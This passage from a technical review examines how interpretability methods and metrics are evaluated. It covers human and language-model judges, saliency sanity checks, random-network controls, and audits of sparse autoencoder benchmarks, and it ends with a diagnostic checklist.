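2. **Combining ratings.** Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters most for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images, one "yes" means only a 6% chance that it is really there, and two mean 31%. The researchers calculated such probabilities with SigLIP's estimate for each image in place of the 1%, which cut the cost about five-fold again.

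Together, the changes reduced the cost for 1,000 descriptions from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The descriptions came from five methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers.

| Method | How it chooses a description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Finds the concept that best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses a model that links images and text to match the neuron to a concept | 0.16 |
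| MAIA | A language model experiments with real, edited and generated images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Finds the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the images that activate the neuron most | 0.12 |

The two methods that rely on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods using language models focus on the strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific. Even the best average is low, partly because of rating errors and partly because one concept may not be enough to describe a neuron.

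Using SigLIP to combine the ratings may have favoured Linear Explanations, because the tested version of that method also uses SigLIP to find its concepts. When the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still ranked first for both classifiers, but its lead over second place was not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

### Language models in place of people

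Many researchers now avoid the cost of human studies by having a language model predict another model's outputs, with and without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains such a predictor and cites earlier evidence that its scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. That correlation may not hold for a new task or a different predictor.

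Hong and Roth's study of follow-up questions gives reason to doubt that language-model judges can stand in for people. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but raised people's accuracy by only 2. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, when unrelated guesses would agree about half the time. The gains aren't exactly comparable, because the judges worked on a larger set of questions and could apparently decline to answer, so some of their gain may come from answering more often.

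A judge can also predict the model without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this on text classifiers, such as one that identifies people's professions from their biographies. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a judge that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, judges that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes too. Explanations added little to these scores. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered only academic words such as "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the same group of professions.

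One remedy, replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", rewards explanations that reveal the names. Poché and colleagues added a control that only links "Class 0" to the word "surgeon". This control reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real method that explained the classifier through concepts. The models used as judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently.

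Even a large gain in prediction accuracy may come from information about the task rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three language models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on another question by 18 to 24 points. Seeing the most influential sentence from the passage raised it by 10 to 17 points, and seeing single influential words barely raised it at all. But reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, helped predict the other two models as well. It added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the others' answers. About three quarters of the gain could therefore come from facts about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers.

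Automated scoring has worked better on simpler judgements, such as whether an image contains a lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues first scored five methods with SigLIP alone, and human raters put them in the same order for one of the two classifiers. For the other, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second when SigLIP had no part in combining the ratings, but Linear Explanations stayed first. The raters and SigLIP performed the same task on each image. A simulation study tries to measure how an explanation changes a person's expectations, and that change depends on what the person already knows.

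Before relying on a language-model judge, an evaluator should have the judge and the intended users predict the same sample of cases, then compare how much each method improves their predictions. If a method improves the judge's score by 20 points and people's by 2, the judge's score is a poor measure of the method's value to people, even if both groups rank it first. If a full study with people is too expensive, Poché and colleagues recommend using several judges, more cases that the model gets wrong, tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and a control that leaks the labels. Another control is an explanation taken from a different model, because any gain from it cannot come from information about the model being tested.

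## Checking whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark produces a ranking even if its scores have nothing to do with the quality of explanations. The easiest check is to score meaningless explanations and see whether they do badly. Evaluators can then measure how much scores vary by chance, compare the scores with a known truth, and see whether different metrics agree.

### Maps of trained and random networks

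*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found regions of the fish's brain that predicted social emotions. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way, by producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

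In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two tests for this problem. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heatmap. In the first test, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which could memorise its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives nearly the same map for both networks in either test, the map cannot show what the network learned.

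When layers were made random, the maps from Gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using a late layer. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. So did a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a network. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a person judging by eye would probably not notice the problem.

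For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird stayed visible in the maps after they randomised several groups of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reran the test and found that randomising the weights changed the maps of every method that leaves the gradients unmodified.

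### What the randomisation test can show

The test assumes that a trained and a random network should have different explanations. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that whether they should differ depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so even correct maps may look the same for both networks.

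They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks had to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both halves. This was true of both ordinary gradients and Guided Backprop, so Guided Backprop does depend on what the network has learned, at least on these tasks. The evidence is mainly example maps.

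Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One is that a method that gave every pixel a random score would get an almost perfect result, because it would produce a different map each time. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which may be partly why they do well.

The other objection is that randomising only the top layers should leave a faithful map partly unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 possible classes still correlated with the original scores.

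Guided Backprop also did better than Gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. This does not prove that Guided Backprop is more faithful, because such tests have their own faults, as the earlier results on reference inputs show. But it is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It is safer to use that change only to reject a method, and only when the task requires different maps.

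### Interpretable features in random language models

Researchers can also use random networks to test a metric. If explanations of a random network score as well as explanations of a trained one, a high score is not evidence that a method has found something the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They then scored the SAE features by automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a feature and uses that description to predict where the feature is active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models.

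The metric did have some sensitivity. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

The difference between these two controls suggests an explanation. In an ordinary random network, the word "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, and the random weights scramble it the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict well when that feature is active. The description is correct, but it is about the text rather than anything the network learned.

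Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with another measurement, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words and word pieces. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they mostly responded to one or a few. A benchmark could report this measure alongside the interpretability score.

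### Autoencoders with random parts

The SAE itself can also be partly random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds these directions up to rebuild the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave one part random values, restricted how far training could change it, and trained the rest as usual. The table compares their main results for these SAEs with those for fully trained ones.

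| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties come mainly from the mildest restriction, which still let the SAEs learn a good deal. Each decoder direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8, a turn of about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative.

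SAEs whose decoder directions were completely fixed did worse on two of the tests. They reconstructed only 0.58 of the variation, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62. In at least one setting, however, both kinds of SAE still scored 0.70 on sparse probing.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the set of SAE metrics described earlier, using two other controls. One was an SAE with entirely random directions and encoder weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active features. The other was a trained SAE with a shuffled decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction. The table also includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. TPP and SCR are targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, here with ten features removed.

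| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL (one of its scores) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random SAE scored lower on every metric, although the drop in TPP could be chance because the trained SAE's score varied a lot between runs. Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three metrics, which depend only on when each feature is active and so can't be used to check whether a feature's direction is right.

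The random SAE's score also makes the trained SAE's score less impressive. In a sparse probing task, guessing scores about 0.50, the random SAE scores 0.744, and the trained SAE scores 0.858. The random SAE beats guessing, even though it has learned nothing, because among thousands of random features some will correlate with almost any concept.

Together, the two studies suggest that most of these metrics can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, but can't reliably distinguish it from one that has learned only part of what it should. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not a judgment of SAEs themselves.

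### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at once. Some features were far more common than others, as seems true in language models. Four SAE designs each rebuilt about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

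Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing almost all the rare features, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

Common features are only part of the explanation. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the same three designs still rebuilt about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. One design closely matched only three. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was possible.

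### Two metrics that pass a random control

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) reported more encouraging results for SAEs trained on image models. Its first metric uses images that people have labelled with attributes, such as a striped belly on a bird. For each attribute, the metric finds the group of SAE features whose activity best matches the labels. Larger SAEs have more features that could match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

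The second metric uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute. For example, when a plain belly becomes striped, the features matched to stripes should switch on and those matched to a plain belly should switch off. Of the metrics Klotz and colleagues tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

The two metrics can favour different SAEs. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but often responded less accurately to the changed images. The responses to changed images are stronger evidence, since a feature can match a label just because the attribute often appears with something else. It is not yet known whether either metric would detect the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which are harder to tell apart from trained ones.

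### Five requirements for a metric

Passing a random control shows that a metric responds to something learned. It does not show that the metric can choose between two trained SAEs, which is what researchers usually want from it. Chanin, who also helped to develop SAEBench, set out five requirements:

- The score follows the true quality of an SAE wherever that quality is known.
- It rises as training proceeds.
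- It stays nearly the same when someone repeats the evaluation on the same SAE.
- It differs between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) to the next.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order when someone changes a setting that should not matter.

No single experiment can test all five, so Chanin repeated evaluations of the same SAEs, followed SAEs through training, and tested SAEs on artificial data with known features.

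### How far apart two scores must be

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, with a different random seed each time. The seed affects choices such as which examples or features the evaluation uses. Because the SAE did not change, any difference between the scores was noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (one of its scores) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
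| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs evaluated once each. If s is the standard deviation, then

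smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 accounts for variation in both scores. The factor 2.78 sets the confidence level at 95%. It would be 1.96 if s were known precisely, but five runs give only a rough estimate.

Suppose one SAE scores 0.094 on TPP with 50 features removed, and a new design scores 0.150. Since the standard deviation is 0.021, the scores would have to differ by about 0.083 to give a good reason to prefer the new design. They differ by only 0.056, so the comparison doesn't justify preferring it, even though its score is 60% higher.

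Repeating the evaluation makes smaller differences between SAEs detectable. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula for averages gives a threshold of about 2.27s, or 0.048, so a difference of 0.056 between the averages would be reliable. With five runs, the threshold is about 1.46s, or 0.031. (The audit's text gives lower multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from its formula.) In many cases the noise also differed between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, so evaluators should measure it on their own SAEs.

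### Following SAEs through training

Training the same SAE design again with a new seed gives a different SAE, so a reliable difference between two SAEs does not show that one design is better. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one design three times each. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from the variant rather than the training seed or the checkpoint.

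The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that noise would reach less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. For nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give this result for about 13 scores, so this does not show that the metrics are worse than chance. But on those nine scores, someone who trained each variant only once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

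Chanin also followed four very different SAEs through a longer training run. sae-probes separated these SAEs well, with a spread between them five to seven times the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error and less than two for automated interpretation.

TPP and SCR scores sometimes fell as SAEs were trained. With 50 or more features removed, both scores fell for all four SAEs. With ten removed, the standard setting for SCR, the SCR score still fell for two of them. If these scores accurately measured SAE quality, the declines would mean that training made those SAEs worse.

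### Checking metrics against known features

A metric could meet all the other requirements and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The main version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not. For example, "dog" might require "animal" and exclude "cat". Some features are much more common than others.

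To make one activation, the program picks a set of active features that obeys these rules, gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions and a constant. An SAE is trained only on the sums, and researchers can then compare what it learned with the true features.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven levels of sparsity, each with room for 4,096 features. He rewrote the benchmark tasks in terms of the known features, so a probing task became "is feature 1,347 active?". The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with a ranking by how closely their directions matched the true ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The three columns give results for 1, 4 and 16 features in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed features in the other metrics.

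| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth reasonably well but could not distinguish the better SAEs from one another. With 16 features, nearly all of these SAEs scored above 0.99 on the single-feature tasks, even though the match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

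TPP scores had no relation to the truth at the standard setting of ten. They agreed better with the truth on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, where there should have been no relation. Something other than the quality of the learned features must therefore affect the score.

SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting, but when Chanin tested a perfect SAE, built from the true features, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. The audit does not establish why. One possibility is that a perfect SAE stores an unwanted concept in a single feature, so removing the ten most closely associated features also deletes nine that carry something useful. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose only that concept.

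Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR to evaluate SAEs, and the evidence supports this. The evidence for using sae-probes is good but less complete. The sae-probes benchmark had very little noise and separated different designs best, probably because it uses many more datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully. However, the test with known features covered only the older version of sparse probing, and neither version detects a shuffled decoder.

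This test could not cover automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound for SAEs because a design that fails when the activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model. A metric that fails on SynthSAEBench is also hard to trust, but one that passes may still fail on real models.

### Agreement between metrics

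Evaluators can check whether a metric is consistent even when nobody knows the correct answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed three tests from psychology, where researchers also measure things they cannot observe directly. They applied the tests to one network that classified small photographs, using four attribution methods and an edge detector. To compute the metrics, they removed the most important pixels first, removed the least important first, or changed one pixel at a time and compared the effect with that pixel's importance score.

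The first test measures whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the methods are ranked in the same order every time, and 0 means the order is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, so the rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest alpha fell to 0.37. The average scores over 10,000 images were precise, but they were of little use for deciding which method to trust for any one image.

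The second test measures whether images that score high with one explanation method also score high with the others. The average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues treat a high correlation as a good sign, but it can also mean that the score depends more on the image than on the explanation. For example, some predictions collapse after any small change to the image, whichever pixels an explanation ranks first.

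The third test measures whether metrics meant to capture the same quality agree. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input did best when the most important pixels were replaced first. When the least important were replaced first, both did worse than the edge detector, which was among the best. The edge detector does not use the network, so its success is due to a fault in the metric. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information.

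Across single images, SHAP's scores on the two deletion metrics had a correlation of 0.77. Since a high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, SHAP tended to do well by one metric on the images where it did badly by the other, unless the researchers reversed one of the scales, which they do not mention. This pattern would make sense if both scores mostly reflected how fragile each prediction was.

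Tomsett and colleagues warn that these results come from one network and may not hold elsewhere. Chanin found a related pattern in SAEBench. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs but only 0.08 for similar ones, though each figure comes from only four SAEs. Agreement on very different SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the metrics can reliably rank similar ones, which are what researchers usually compare.

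A metric must be consistent, but consistency is not enough. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses these tests for other image metrics, notes that a reliable metric need not be valid. A metric that counted the bright pixels in a heatmap would give the same result every time without measuring how good the explanation is. Two metrics can also disagree without either being faulty, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that metrics can test different claims.

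### A checklist

When a method scores no better than a random control, either the metric or the method could be at fault. Using the metric to score an explanation that is known to be correct, such as the attribution for the small loan model, can show which.

The perfect SAE scored below 11 imperfect ones on SCR. The fault must lie in the benchmark, because no flaw in an SAE design could produce that result. The near-ties in the experiments with partly random SAEs are harder to interpret, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. On artificial data, both the metric and the SAEs were partly at fault. Reconstruction was a poor indicator of whether an SAE had found the true features, and three of the four designs missed most of them.

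| Check | Bad result | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Score a known correct explanation and several random ones | The correct one does not clearly win | The metric |
| Score the method against the same random ones | The method does not win, although the correct explanation did | The method |
| Apply the method to a trained and a random network, on a task where the explanations should differ | The explanations stay the same | The method |
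| Repeat the evaluation with new seeds | The difference between two methods is below the threshold | Neither yet; more runs are needed |
| Train the SAE or other learned explainer again | The winner changes | The comparison, which had too few training runs |
| Change a setting that the claim does not mention | The ranking changes by more than noise can explain | The metric |
| Compare with another metric for the same claim | The metrics disagree by more than noise can explain | At least one of the metrics |
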